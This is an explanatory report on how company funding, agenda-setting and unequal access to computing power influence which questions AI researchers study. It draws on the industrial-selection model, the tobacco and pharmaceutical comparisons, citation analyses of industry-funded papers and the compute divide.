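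According to the University of Sydney, more than 40% of publications from research funded by Coca-Cola and a cocoa research centre run by Mars were about physical activity. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* contrasts this with the 10% that were about highly processed food. Even if every exercise study is correct, someone who read them all might conclude that obesity depends mainly on exercise.

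This evidence is weaker than the evidence on results. Most of the studies only compare topics at one point in time, and Fabbri and colleagues did not combine them into a single effect size. It is also hard to know which questions scientists would have asked without the sponsor. An earlier paper, *Study sponsorship and the nutrition research agenda* (Fabbri, Chartres and colleagues, 2017), sorted 213 trials of nutritional treatments for obesity by topic and funder. Two thirds of the trials funded by the food industry tested changes to specific nutrients. But fewer than 1% of all the trials tested a whole pattern of eating, and hardly any considered how processed the food was, regardless of who funded them. Scientists can neglect a question for reasons unrelated to company money.

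Critics of AI funding mainly allege bias in the choice of questions. Koch and Peterson call AI research a monoculture because researchers pursue too few approaches, and they do not suggest that the accuracy figures are false. Funding could affect conceptions of intelligence in the same way. A company could help the performance view dominate by paying for a lot of honest work on benchmark scores and very little on how efficiently systems learn. The most precise numbers from medicine, such as Cochrane's 1.27, measure bias in results, which is a different problem. They show that sponsorship can matter even in a field with strict methods, but they can't be applied to AI.

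### Industrial selection

*Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (Holman and Bruner, 2017) uses a disaster in cardiology to explain how money can bias a field even if every scientist in it is honest. Irregular heartbeats, or arrhythmias, precede most heart attacks, and in the late 1970s cardiologists disagreed about how to test drugs that suppress them. A group around Harvard counted deaths, which took years and was very expensive. Others, including Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle, measured whether the drug made the heartbeat more regular, which took days or weeks.

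Drug companies funded the researchers who used the quick measure. When Winkle noticed potentially deadly side effects and began more rigorous studies, the companies cancelled the contracts. Researchers whose methods still suited the companies published prolifically, wrote textbooks and sat on government advisory panels. The quick measure became the default, even for scientists without industry money. In 1989, a large randomised trial found that the drugs greatly increased the risk of death. By one estimate, the drugs had killed tens of thousands of people, and possibly hundreds of thousands.

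Holman and Bruner stress that Morganroth favoured the quick measure before working with industry and did not change position afterwards. The companies found scientists who already used a convenient method and made them more productive, without having to corrupt anyone. Holman and Bruner call this industrial selection. Tobacco companies sometimes worked more directly. *Changing conclusions on secondhand smoke in a sudden infant death syndrome review* describes an industry-funded review whose conclusions about secondhand smoke changed.

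To rule out unconscious bias as well, Holman and Bruner simulated communities of 20 researchers whose beliefs money could not affect. Each researcher keeps testing whichever of two options looks better so far, shares the data with colleagues and updates by Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence. Giving no drug succeeds 50% of the time and giving the drug succeeds 45% of the time, so the drug is worse. But researchers use different methods, and some methods make the drug look better than it is. The sponsor funds researcher i if

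b(i) > b + T

where b is the drug's true success rate, b(i) is the rate that researcher i's method tends to show, and T is how much flattery the sponsor requires. Funding adds F trials per round to the 50 to 100 that a researcher would run anyway. From time to time a researcher leaves, and the newcomer takes up the method of researcher k with probability

E(k) / Σ E(n)

where E(k) is the number of trials that k runs per round and the sum covers everyone the newcomer could learn from. Funded researchers thus supply more of the data that others rely on, and they also train more of the next generation.

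Even small amounts of funding made the simulated community noticeably less likely to settle on the better option, and larger amounts had a stronger effect. When all the researchers used the same method, the sponsor had no effect because there were no differences in method to select for.

A simpler example shows how fast such a process can run. Suppose two groups of scientists do equal amounts of work. The first group's methods give results that please the sponsor 60% of the time, and the second group's do so 40% of the time. Each group then receives funding, and does work in the next round, in proportion to the pleasing results it has just produced. If the first group's current share of the work is s, its next share is

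0.6s / (0.6s + 0.4(1 − s))

The first group starts with 50% of the work and has 60% after one round. After two rounds it has 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.16), or 69%, and after three it has 77%. After ten rounds it has 98%, although nobody has altered a result or changed their mind. The proportion of all studies that please the sponsor rises only from 50% to 55% by the third round, and it can never pass 60%. Someone who looked only at results would therefore see a slight drift over those three rounds, even though the second group's share of the work had fallen by more than half, from 50% to 23%.

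The effect of an independent funder depends on how it divides its money. If one supplies half the money in this example and always divides it equally, the first group's share levels off at about 59%. If it instead divides the money in proportion to how much work each group did in the last round, the first group still takes over, but more slowly. In Holman and Bruner's simulations, an agency that funded the most productive researchers made the community less reliable, because the sponsor's money had helped those researchers become productive. The agency did much better when it ignored industry-funded trials.

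Holman and Bruner consider three conditions sufficient for industrial selection: a variety of methods, rewards for productivity, and a sponsor that can choose whom to support. AI research plausibly meets all three. The cardiologists' quick measure also resembles a benchmark score, which is easy to obtain and may not track what people care about. But the simulations assume that the sponsor favours the worse option. If deep learning is the better method, the same process would bring researchers to the right answer sooner. Industrial selection could therefore explain how a consensus formed whether or not the consensus is correct.

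### Big Tobacco and Big Tech

*The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2021) compares technology companies with tobacco companies. It takes four aims that historians have attributed to tobacco companies' funding of universities and looks for similar conduct by 14 technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. It focuses mainly on research on the ethics of AI, but also includes data on computer scientists in general.

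| Aim | Tobacco companies | Technology companies |
|---|---|---|
| Look socially responsible | Gave large research grants, mostly for work unrelated to the health effects of tobacco, and showed jurors a list of the universities they had funded | Founded the Partnership on AI with non-profit groups, one of which left because it saw no change in the companies' attitude |
| Influence universities and their events | Withdrew money from a law school's conference after its students helped bring charges over the sale of tobacco to a minor | Sponsored the main machine learning conference at the top level every year from 2015, and supplied organisers for nearly all its ethics workshops |
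| Influence scientists' questions | Had lawyers reject proposals that acknowledged the dangers of smoking, and paid for research on whether pet birds cause lung cancer | Fund many academics; Google told its own scientists to "strike a positive tone" |
| Find sympathetic academics | Secretly sought European scientists who might testify against limits on secondhand smoke | Eric Schmidt, formerly of Google, took advice on which AI ethicists his foundation should fund |

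The tobacco column is more damning than the technology column. Withdrawing money as a punishment is worse than sponsoring a conference, and rejecting proposals that admit a danger is worse than asking employees for a positive tone. The evidence also differs, because lawsuits forced tobacco companies to release internal documents, whereas the case against technology companies relies on leaks, journalism and public records. Abdalla and Abdalla acknowledge this. They do not claim that the companies intend to distort research, but they think the money distorts it anyway.

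They looked up the funding of computer science research faculty at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto. Of the 149 whose funding they could determine, 77 (52%) had at some point received a grant or award from one of the companies. The share was 58% both among those who worked on AI (48 of 83) and among those who had published on AI ethics (19 of 33). When they also counted company support during graduate study and any past employment, including internships, the share rose to 84% of all faculty and 97% of those who had published on AI ethics.

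These percentages exclude another 118 professors, 44% of the total, whose funding Abdalla and Abdalla could not determine. The true figure could be anywhere from 29%, if none of them had company grants, to 73%, if all of them did. The four universities are also among the richest and best connected in the field, and Abdalla and Abdalla warn against generalising from them. The broadest measure counts very slight connections, such as a single summer internship years earlier.

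A more basic limit is that the data show who received money but not what the recipients went on to write. Barnes and Bero compared the conclusions of authors with and without industry ties, but Abdalla and Abdalla made no such comparison. Their figures show that company money is common enough to have a wide influence, but not that it affects what researchers conclude. The figures also don't suggest that companies single out ethicists for grants, since AI faculty as a whole were just as likely to have received one.

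### How far the comparison holds

Tobacco companies knew their product was deadly and paid for research to make the danger seem uncertain. AI companies, by contrast, mostly promote an approach whose results others can check. If a company reports that a larger model translates better or writes better code, its customers and rivals can test the model, and a company that deceived itself about this would lose money. Abdalla and Abdalla concede that technology companies have probably done more good than harm, and that harm from a recommendation algorithm is much harder to demonstrate than a death from smoking. They say they chose the tobacco comparison partly to provoke a gut reaction, because academics who read early drafts could not see how funding might sway them.

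Customers can find out whether a model works, but not whether an approach that nobody funded would have worked better. Testing a product also can't settle whether high scores amount to intelligence, and outsiders can't test the systems without access, which companies control. The drug industry is probably a closer parallel to AI than the tobacco industry is, because its products often work and its trials are often well run. The makers of the heart drugs may have sincerely believed in them.

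Even so, the methods that exposed bias in drug research are hard to apply to AI. *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* explains that researchers can measure funding effects in medicine because most trials declare their funding and are uniform enough to compare. It is also obvious that a drug trial favours its sponsor when the sponsor's drug works, but much less clear what result would favour the sponsor of an AI paper. Most papers that introduce a method report that it beats earlier ones, whoever funded them. A finding that small models can match large ones might hurt a company that sells access to large models and help one that sells phones. Studies of industry-funded AI papers have therefore tended to count topics and citations.

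AI also has no equivalent of the trial registries that let Oostrom estimate how many trials went unpublished. If a company trains 20 models and describes only the best one, outsiders usually cannot learn about the other 19. Most of the medical evidence comes from clinical trials, but much AI research is more like basic science. *How Basic Scientists Help the Pharmaceutical Industry Market Drugs* notes that much less is known about company funding of basic science.

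### Disclosure rules that could carry over

The easiest rule to copy is that every paper should state who paid for it and what financial interests its authors have. This is already routine in some areas of medicine. In *Conflicts of interest and industry funding declared in systematic reviews of interventions*, Czajkowski and Olsson (2025) found that the proportion of reviews with a conflict-of-interest statement rose from 79% in 2010 to 94% in 2019. For AI, the statement would have to cover computing power, data and access to models as well as cash. Abdalla and Abdalla go further, proposing that every researcher post a full funding history online, because missing information was the biggest obstacle to their own study. Disclosure would also help people assess conflicts of interest in safety research.

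Disclosure is a weak remedy on its own. *Research on policy mechanisms to address funding bias and conflicts of interest* reviewed studies of how well biomedical authors follow disclosure rules and found a median compliance rate of 33% for journal articles. It also found that disclosure policies often fail to reduce the risks they address, and that researchers have hardly studied the alternatives.

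Disclosure is also poorly suited to revealing industrial selection. Bero (2018), in *Influences on Evidence*, defines a conflict of interest as a circumstance in which a secondary interest, such as personal gain, might unduly influence a professional judgement. Preferring a particular topic or paradigm does not count. A scientist who has always believed in scaling, and who receives a company grant for that reason, could declare the grant in full without telling readers how the company chose that scientist over a sceptic. The University of Sydney reported that Bero has also called for disclosure of sponsors' influence on research questions. For AI, this would mean stating who proposed the project and whether the company had turned down other versions of it.

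Registering studies in advance is the remedy with the best evidence. From 2005, leading medical journals refused to publish trials that researchers had not registered before enrolling patients. Oostrom found that the sponsorship effect was significantly smaller after that, although other transparency rules changed in the same years. AI researchers could register planned comparisons between methods, including the benchmarks and rival systems they will use, which would make it harder to report only the flattering comparisons. Registration would not suit exploratory work. Conferences also have less leverage than medical journals, because an AI company can publish a report on its own website and still have it widely read.

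Some journals no longer rely on disclosure and refuse industry-funded research. Iso, Matsuo and colleagues (2018), in *New Policy of the Journal of Epidemiology*, announced that their journal would no longer consider research funded by the tobacco industry. A similar ban on company-funded work would exclude a large part of AI research, and Abdalla and Abdalla do not ask for one. They want people who study the effects of technology on society to be financially independent, but they accept that company money is more reasonable for technical problems. They also suggest that companies could give money to national funding bodies instead of to individual scientists. Holman and Bruner's simulations suggest that if those bodies simply rewarded the longest publication lists, much of the money would go to researchers whom companies had already helped.

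## Company grants, authorship and citations

*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch, Wahle and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct count of company-funded AI papers. It covers about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences and identifies their funders from the acknowledgements. A paper counts as industry-funded if its authors thank a company for support, whether or not any of them works for a company.

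Gnewuch and colleagues collected 78,333 funder names from Scopus, a bibliographic database. One person looked up the roughly 4,200 names that occurred at least ten times and classed a funder as industry if it was neither public nor non-profit. Software then searched the remaining names for these companies. The category therefore includes small firms as well as Google and Microsoft, despite the paper's title. The ten conferences cover language, computer vision, machine learning and web search, but not NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, because Scopus had no matching data for it.

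Company funding was rare in the 1990s. The industry-funded share was 0.6% in 1998, 4% in 2016 and 11% in 2020, and then fell to 9% in 2022. Public and non-profit bodies funded about five times as many papers as companies did. Citations, however, favour the industry-funded papers:

| Funder named | Papers | Median citations | Mean citations | h-index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company | 4,801 | 86 | 304 | 570 |
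| Public or non-profit body | 25,190 | 44 | 171 | 893 |
| None | 19,820 | 10 | 49 | 380 |

To compare groups of such different sizes, Gnewuch and colleagues devised the Citation Preference Ratio:

CPR = citations a group receives ÷ (all citations × the group's share of papers)

Suppose 10 of 100 papers are industry-funded, and the 100 papers receive 1,000 citations in total. If citations were spread evenly, the industry-funded papers would receive 100. If they receive 150 instead, their ratio is 1.5. A ratio above 1 means that a group's papers receive more citations than average.

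Gnewuch and colleagues calculated the ratio for each year and found that it passed 1 for industry-funded papers in 2021. Papers with no named funder had an even higher ratio until 2022. Applying the same formula to the means in the table gives a very different order: about 2.3 for industry-funded papers, 1.3 for those with other funders and 0.4 for those with none. The ratio depends heavily on which papers are included. The yearly ratios are based on the references in AI papers, which include a lot of older work from outside the ten conferences, and this may explain the difference.

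### Checking the statistics

Gnewuch and colleagues report a correlation of 0.133 between funding type and citations, which would mean that funding accounts for about 1.8% of the variance in citations, not the 13.3% they state. The share of variance is the square of the correlation. They also attribute the correlation to Levene's test, which checks whether groups are equally spread out and does not measure correlation. The gap between the medians could still be real, because the correlation can be small when citations vary enormously within each group and only a tenth of the papers are industry-funded. But knowing who funded a paper is little help in predicting how often it will be cited.

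Gnewuch and colleagues also state that 12% of industry-funded papers had a high citation impact, compared with 4% of papers with other funders and 2% of papers with no funder. They calculated these percentages by dividing each group's h-index by its number of papers. A group's h-index is the largest number h such that h of its papers have at least h citations each. An industry-funded paper therefore needed 570 citations to count as high-impact, while a paper with a public or non-profit funder needed 893.

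Dividing the h-index by group size favours small groups even when the papers are equally well cited. Suppose that in two groups the proportion of papers with at least c citations is 10/c. A group of 1,000 papers has an h-index of 100, because a tenth of its papers have at least 100 citations, so it scores 10%. A group of 4,000 has an h-index of 200, because a twentieth of its papers have at least 200 citations, so it scores 5%. The group with public or non-profit funders is 5.2 times as large as the industry-funded group, which scored 12%. If citations followed this pattern in both, the larger group would score about 5%. It scored 3.5%, so most of the gap could be due to size.

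The medians do not have this flaw, but it is unclear which years they cover. The abstract dates the papers to 1998–2022, while the heading above the citation figures refers to the last five years. If the older papers are included, the comparison mixes papers that have had two decades to gather citations with papers that have had two years. A paper can also acknowledge both a company and a research council, but the three groups add up exactly to the total, so each paper was counted in only one. If papers with both kinds of funder were counted as industry-funded, part of that group's lead may come from having more funding overall.

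The claim that industry-funded research is insular rests on a small difference. Gnewuch and colleagues compared papers with industry funding, papers with other funders and papers with none. The share of references going to industry-funded work was about 2 percentage points higher in industry-funded papers than the average across all three groups. The other two groups favoured papers from their own group by more than that, though they are larger and so have more of their own papers to cite. From 2018 to 2022, the share of references going to industry-funded work rose by 41% in industry-funded papers, 44% in papers with other funders and 39% in papers with none. Because the increases were similar, there is little sign that industry-funded researchers were turning inward.

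The preference for recent work is also slight. The average reference was 4.79 years old in industry-funded papers, 4.92 in papers with other funders and about 5 in papers with none. The gap between industry-funded papers and those with other funders is about seven weeks. Language models are a young subject, so people who study them would cite recent work whoever funded their research.

### Counting employers instead of funders

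Most other studies look at where authors work, and count a paper as industry-affiliated if a company employs at least one of its authors. These counts run much higher than counts of company-funded papers. In *The Elephant in the Room*, Abdalla, Wahle and colleagues (2023) analysed 78,187 papers on natural language processing. The share with an author at one of the 100 largest listed technology companies rose from 5% in 2017 to 14% in 2022. In 2019–2021 it was about 20% at ACL and 25% at EMNLP, the field's two main conferences. Gnewuch and colleagues took their language papers from the same two conferences, and only 11% of those from 2018–2022 named a company as funder. The true gap is probably wider, because Abdalla and colleagues took their list of companies from the New York Stock Exchange, which leaves out private ones such as OpenAI.

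The gap probably exists mainly because employees have no grant to acknowledge. Their company pays their salaries and supplies their computers, and few would thank it as a funder. Google (2026) announced that its researchers were presenting over 130 papers at ICML, a machine learning conference that it also sponsored. A count based on acknowledgements could miss many of these and class a paper written entirely by Google staff as unfunded.

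University researchers often leave funders out too, and papers need not disclose company ties. Abdalla and colleagues found that few authors mention funding or employment in their acknowledgements, so the team looked up the CVs of 681 authors from ACL's 2022 conference. Of these, 30% worked for a company. Among students with information online, 74% had held a company scholarship or internship, and most faculty had received company money at some point.

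Affiliation has the opposite weakness, because it misses a professor who has a large company grant but no company job. It also counts a paper even if only one of its eight authors works for a company. Affiliation is becoming harder to interpret too, since many of the leading authors at NeurIPS in 2025 combined university posts with positions at major AI laboratories, according to AI World. Neither measure records amounts, so a small gift of computing credits counts as much as a grant that pays for a whole research group.

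### Counts since 2022

The funding data end in 2022, the year OpenAI released ChatGPT. More recent counts all use affiliation, and they give conflicting evidence on whether companies have withdrawn. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to classify 56,800 papers from five conferences, this time including NeurIPS. The share with a company author peaked between 2018 and 2021 and had fallen by 2024. *Investigating Industry-Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence* (Yamauchi and Katsurai, 2025) extracted affiliations from 20,549 papers at two general AI conferences, AAAI and IJCAI. The share written jointly by university and company researchers peaked around 2020 and 2021 and declined through 2023. Academics led most of these joint papers.

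Preprints, which researchers post online without waiting for peer review, show no such decline. Maganur and Kejriwal (2026), in *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration*, classified AI preprints from 2021 to 2025. Among those with known affiliations, the share with a company author fell from about 38% in 2021 to 35% in 2025. But more than a third of the 2025 preprints had no clear affiliation, so they checked 50 unclear ones from each year by hand. If those small samples are representative, the true share was about 35% in 2021 and 36% in 2025.

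Gnewuch and colleagues suggest that the drop in their data may have occurred because companies now publish important work outside conferences, and these results fit that explanation. Meta, for instance, released its paper on the LLaMA language model only as a preprint. But the studies cover different sets of papers, so they can't show that the work missing from conferences is appearing elsewhere.

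Estimates of company authorship depend even more on which papers are counted than on the year. *Eleven Years of BRACIS* (2026) found that the share of papers with a company author at a Brazilian AI conference rose from 3.6% in 2015 to 7.6% in 2025. Poleg's *Share of AI Papers with Corporate Authors* used OpenAlex, a much broader index of research, and found that company authors contributed to only a small minority of AI articles as late as 2025. The claim that companies dominate AI research is therefore much stronger for elite conferences than for the field as a whole.

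### Why company papers get more citations

Researchers may cite company papers because the work is better, because it provides something they need, or because it is easier to notice. In a 2024 study of AI conference papers, Liang and colleagues found that industry teams produced more state-of-the-art models and that their papers were more likely to be highly cited (summarized in a review table in *Quantifying the Knowledge Proximity Between Academic and Industry Research*, 2026). Citations may therefore partly reward better work, though companies' greater resources could also explain the findings.

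Widely used tools are another explanation for the citation gap. Gnewuch and colleagues give the example of PyTorch, a software library Meta created for building neural networks. Someone who studies robots in the tradition of Brooks may cite PyTorch because the robot's vision software runs on it, without sharing any view of intelligence held at Meta. But a few famous tools would raise the mean citation count far more than the median, and industry-funded papers also lead on the median, so such tools can't account for the whole gap.

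In the Brazilian data, the 40 older papers with company authors averaged 30 citations, compared with 7.5 for the rest. The median was 4 in both groups, so a few highly cited papers seem to account for the higher average.

In *Industry and Academic Research in Computer Vision*, Kotseruba, Papagelis and Tsotsos (2021) tested two explanations for why company papers are cited more, using 14,686 papers from 2010 to 2019. Papers written entirely by company researchers averaged 23 citations from other papers in the dataset, joint papers 11 and academic papers 10. The citation lead belonged almost entirely to the 548 company-only papers, fewer than 4% of the total, and working with a company brought university researchers hardly any advantage. Company and university researchers released their code about equally often, so Kotseruba and colleagues ruled out code-sharing as the cause. They did not measure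 how many people used the code, so their test does not capture the popularity of a tool like PyTorch. They also tested whether researchers picked up company papers from other papers' reference lists, and found only a weak effect in some years.

Where a paper is published can affect its citations as much as who funded it. Jurgens (2026), in *The Future of NLP May Not Be at NLP Conferences*, matched similar papers and estimated that a language paper receives 75% to 118% more citations at a general machine learning conference than at a language conference. Gnewuch and colleagues compared medians of 86 and 44, a gap of about 95%, without adjusting for venue, so venue could explain part of the lead. It is unlikely to explain all of it, because companies funded similar shares of the language papers (11%) and the machine learning papers (10%).

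Citation rates also differ among companies. Abdalla and colleagues divided each language paper's citations by its age in years and found a median of 8.0 for Meta, 4.5 for Google's parent company Alphabet, 2.8 for Microsoft and 1.6 for IBM, compared with 3.2 for Stanford. If company money or prestige were enough to attract citations, IBM, which is among the companies with the most language papers, would probably have a higher median.

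None of these studies separates the effect of a grant from the choice of who receives it. Companies may pick researchers whose work others already cite, which is how industrial selection would begin. A better test would compare researchers who narrowly won a company grant with those who narrowly missed one, but only the companies know who they are.

### Setting an agenda without a grant

Companies can also try to influence what researchers study without funding them. In October 2026 Meredith Ringel Morris of Google DeepMind gave the opening keynote at CSCW, a conference on how people use computers to work together. Prochaska (2026), who was in the audience, describes the talk in *Industrial Illusions*. Morris first asked for a show of hands on where people worked, and nearly everyone was from a university. Morris then listed research problems such as collaboration between people and AI, and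 AI that directs human workers. Prochaska heard an "implied threat" that researchers must adapt to an AI-focused future led by the big laboratories or be left behind.

That is one listener's interpretation, and Prochaska adds that Morris meant well and set out to be provocative. The abstract published by CSCW (2026) is milder. In it, Morris argues that the field should expand to include interactions between people and AI because its mix of social science and technology suits it to the task, and promises to discuss how academic research can complement industry's. Morris co-chaired the conference in 2016 and served on its steering committee. According to the Community Data Science Collective's *Report back from CSCW 2026*, other attendees also kept asking, in panels and conversations, what the field's role in AI research should be, including whether it should take up "industry-facing problems".

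Google DeepMind's sponsorship was worth only $5,000 to $10,000, and Prochaska complains that companies now offer the field few jobs and hardly any sponsorship in return for following their agenda. There is no evidence yet that any university researcher changed topic after the talk, but if one did, neither acknowledgements nor affiliations would show the company's part in it.

Prochaska also made rough counts of papers at CSCW and at CHI, a larger conference to which Google gave $50,000, using AI to sort them by title and abstract. AI was the subject of about 19% of papers at both conferences in 2023. By 2026 the share was 31% at CSCW and 42% at CHI. Prochaska suspects that companies mainly want research that accepts their assumptions, and critical papers did make up a smaller share of AI research at CHI than at CSCW. But that share rose from 7% to 13% at CHI over the same three years, while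 it stayed at about 24% at CSCW.

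## How access to computing power limits which ideas can be tested

A university researcher who takes no company money and ignores company agendas may still need a company's computers. AI researchers judge methods largely by their benchmark scores, so an idea about intelligence gains standing when someone shows that it works at the scale of the best systems. Few universities can run experiments that large, so companies decide whether to test the ideas that require them. Everyone else has to judge those ideas from small experiments or leave them alone.

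Small experiments can mislead because a method's advantage often changes with the size of the training run. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates this with invented numbers. "Mixture of experts", a design in which each input uses only part of the network, might be 1.1 times as efficient as a standard network in a training run of 10^20 operations, but four times as efficient in a run of 10^25.

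A typical research team could detect only the smaller gain. In *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact*, Chen, Bao and colleagues (2026) recorded the hardware reported in papers at three language-processing conferences. In 2025 the median computing speed was 1,248 trillion operations per second, the theoretical maximum of four Nvidia A100 GPUs, graphics chips commonly used to train neural networks. At that speed the smaller run would take 22 hours and the larger one about 250 years. A team that found a 10% gain might reasonably drop the idea.

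Today's language models use a network design called the transformer. According to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, its lead over an older design, the LSTM, grows with scale.

This dependence on scale affects rival conceptions of intelligence unequally. If a critic of deep learning trains a small network and finds that it cannot plan, a believer in scaling can reply that a larger one might. If the critic then builds a small system on a different principle and it does well, the believer can reply that it may not keep its lead at larger sizes. Both replies are reasonable, and testing either takes a great deal of compute. Other claims take less compute to test. Researchers can measure how efficiently a small system learns, which is what matters in Chollet's account, and Brooks's robots depended more on having bodies than on processing power.

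### The hardware lottery

In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) made an earlier version of this argument, about the kind of computing hardware available rather than the amount. An idea wins this lottery if it succeeds because it suits the hardware and software of its time, whether or not it is better than its rivals.

Hooker's main example is the long neglect of neural networks. By the end of the 1980s researchers had most of the algorithms they needed, including backpropagation, which calculates how to adjust a network's parameters to reduce its errors. But training a network is mostly multiplying matrices (big tables of numbers), and ordinary processors did this slowly because they had a single narrow channel to memory. GPUs perform many simple multiplications at once. In 2012 Google researchers used 16,000 processor cores to train a network to recognise cats. A year later another team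 solved the same task with two processor cores and four GPUs.

The available tools gave symbolic AI an advantage. Until the mid-1990s most AI students had to learn LISP or Prolog, programming languages well suited to logic, and several experimental computers of the period favoured the same kind of program. Hooker doubts that anyone can separate symbolic AI's long popularity from the tools that made it convenient. Brooks had made a similar complaint about the first computers.

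The early lottery was largely luck, because nobody designed video-game chips to promote a view of intelligence. Company money matters more now, because chip makers design for the methods that already sell. Hooker estimated that a new chip costs $30 million to $80 million and takes two to three years to develop, which makes untried ideas a poor investment. Capsule networks, an image-recognition design meant to handle rotated objects better, ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on chips built for standard neural networks. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) raises the same concern about text diffusion, an alternative to the transformer for generating text.

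Researchers have some influence over hardware too. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) recommends writing algorithms for chips that are not yet common, which would help create a market for them. Hooker expected new chips to accommodate techniques such as pruning, which removes parts of a network so that it needs less computation. But pruning makes the mainstream approach more efficient, which gives chip makers a reason to support it that does not apply to rival approaches.

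The harder problem for Hooker's argument is that nobody can rerun history with different chips. Capsule networks may simply have been a worse idea. Hooker, who worked at Google at the time, acknowledges the difficulty and does not argue that deep learning is a mistake. The essay argues that other models of intelligence exist, since human brains learn from far fewer examples and use very little energy, and that current hardware may be keeping researchers from finding them.

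### How the compute divide opened

*The De-democratization of AI* (Ahmed and Wahed, 2020) uses AlexNet's victory in 2012 to estimate who gained from deep learning. Few people had foreseen how much GPUs would matter, so organisations had not prepared. Ahmed and Wahed gathered 171,394 papers from 57 computer science conferences, including some in fields that deep learning had hardly affected. They used those fields to build a "synthetic control", an estimate of how much each kind of organisation would have published at AI conferences if deep learning had not taken off.

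| Organisations | Papers per AI conference per year, compared with the estimate |
|---|---|
| Large technology firms | 44 more |
| Universities ranked 1–50 in the world | 40 more |
| Universities ranked 201–300 | 14 fewer |
| Universities ranked 301–500 | 5 fewer |

The best universities gained almost as much as the companies did, so there was also a divide within academia. The comparison can't isolate the effect of compute, because deep learning also made companies' data and their ability to hire specialists more valuable. Ahmed and Wahed's evidence for compute in particular is an analysis of the words in the papers, which suggested that large firms published more on deep learning than universities did. A shortage of compute at universities could explain this, but so could a difference in interests.

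Brookings' *What should be done about the growing influence of industry in AI* reports that in 2021 the average company image-recognition model was 29 times larger than the average academic one. Companies built 11% of the biggest AI models in 2010 and 96% in 2021. On 20 benchmarks, companies working alone or with a university had the leading model 26% of the time in 2013 and 90% in 2022.

In *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning*, Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues (2024) examined 650 notable models and defined large-scale models as those in the top quarter for computation in their period. University laboratories produced about 65% of the large-scale models in the early 2010s and about 10% in the early 2020s. Teams made up only of company researchers trained around 81% of large-scale models in 2022. Both this study and the Brookings article criticise the dominance of companies, although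 both involved researchers at FutureTech, an MIT project that takes grants from Microsoft and IBM.

The gap in computing power between company and academic researchers varies widely. Among papers from the 2021 NeurIPS conference, Besiroglu and colleagues found that teams with company authors used hardware about five times as powerful as other teams did. Some company teams had no more computing power than academics, while around 30% had more than the best-equipped academics. The gap was far wider for the largest models. The largest model of its kind from an academic-led team used less than 1% of the computation of the largest company model. An ordinary company researcher may therefore have only a modest advantage, and the gap matters most for ideas that need the largest training runs.

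Besiroglu and colleagues also looked for an effect on research topics, using about 1.2 million papers in 25 areas of machine learning. Where terms such as "GPU" and "large-scale" became 10% more common in abstracts, the share of papers written only by academics fell by 1.73%. Academics may have left those areas because they lacked compute, or they may have stayed while many companies joined. Besiroglu and colleagues also note that academic research is more varied and often doesn't need much compute. Some of the gap in hardware therefore exists because academics choose research that needs less of it.

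### What academics can use now

Companies now build nearly all the prominent models. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* lists 95 notable models from 2025, of which companies made 87, companies and universities together made five, and universities alone made one. A model can qualify for the list by setting a record, attracting many citations or having historical importance, so the list may leave out small systems built on unusual ideas of intelligence, even good ones.

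Academics still write most of the papers about foundation models, which are large models, such as language models, that people can adapt to many uses. In *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied papers from eight conferences between 2022 and 2024. The senior author was an academic on 4,851 of the papers and a company employee on 1,425. The median accepted paper used four GPUs.

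Academics manage this by starting from models that companies have already trained. They most often used Meta's LLaMA models, whose weights (learned parameters) anyone can download. Only 13.3% of the papers concerned pre-training, the initial stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data, and those papers reported significantly more GPUs than the rest. About half of all the papers concerned inference, running a finished model.

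The figure of four GPUs is uncertain and probably low. Only about a sixth of the papers gave the number of GPUs used. Hao and colleagues also surveyed 229 first authors and could compare their answers with the published text for 140 papers. In 46% of these, the authors had used more GPUs than the paper indicated, often for experiments they left out.

Downloadable weights let academics investigate more questions. Someone who thinks intelligence requires symbols can look inside a capable model for anything that works like them, and a critic of benchmark scores can test whether a model can solve unfamiliar problems. Paid access is more limiting because outsiders usually can't see the model's internal workings. Of the 95 notable models, 45 were available this way, through an interface for sending requests to a model on the company's computers. For 80 of the 95, the developer did not release the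 training code, so outsiders cannot repeat the training with one part changed to find out what made the model capable.

Free models can also draw academics towards the approach behind them. Google released its language model BERT in 2018, and the number of NeurIPS papers studying BERT models more than tripled between 2019 and 2021. Besiroglu and colleagues suggest that such models may set standards that pre-empt competing ones. A company that releases a model has already chosen its design, its data and what it learns to predict, so academics can criticise or refine those choices much more easily than they can try different ones.

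Chen and colleagues provide the best evidence that researchers with little compute can still get their work cited. Among papers from 2020 to 2023 that reported their hardware, the fifth with the most computing capability had 84% to 90% of the total capability but only 27% to 32% of the citations. A tenfold increase in capability was associated with a rise of only 3.5 percentile points in a paper's citation ranking, and hardware explained almost none of the variation in that ranking.

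But the ranking compares each paper with others on the same topic from the same year, so it would not show any tendency for compute-heavy topics to draw attention away from the rest of the field. Reported capability was highest in topics such as language modelling and AI agents, and lower in syntax and the study of discourse. The data also cover only published papers, so they leave out ideas that researchers abandoned because they could not afford the experiment.

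### Can small experiments find better algorithms?

If progress came mainly from better ideas, universities might compete without huge computers. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) gives some support to this hope. Kaplan, chief science officer at the AI company Anthropic, wrote that improved algorithms have dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years, and that most of the company's 2026 models took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. This counts against the view that companies lead simply by buying ever larger training runs.

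Better algorithms do not bring those models within a university's reach. Four A100s at full speed would need about 2,500 years to perform 10^26 operations, and 25 years to perform a hundredth as many. Companies also use a lot of compute to find better algorithms. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

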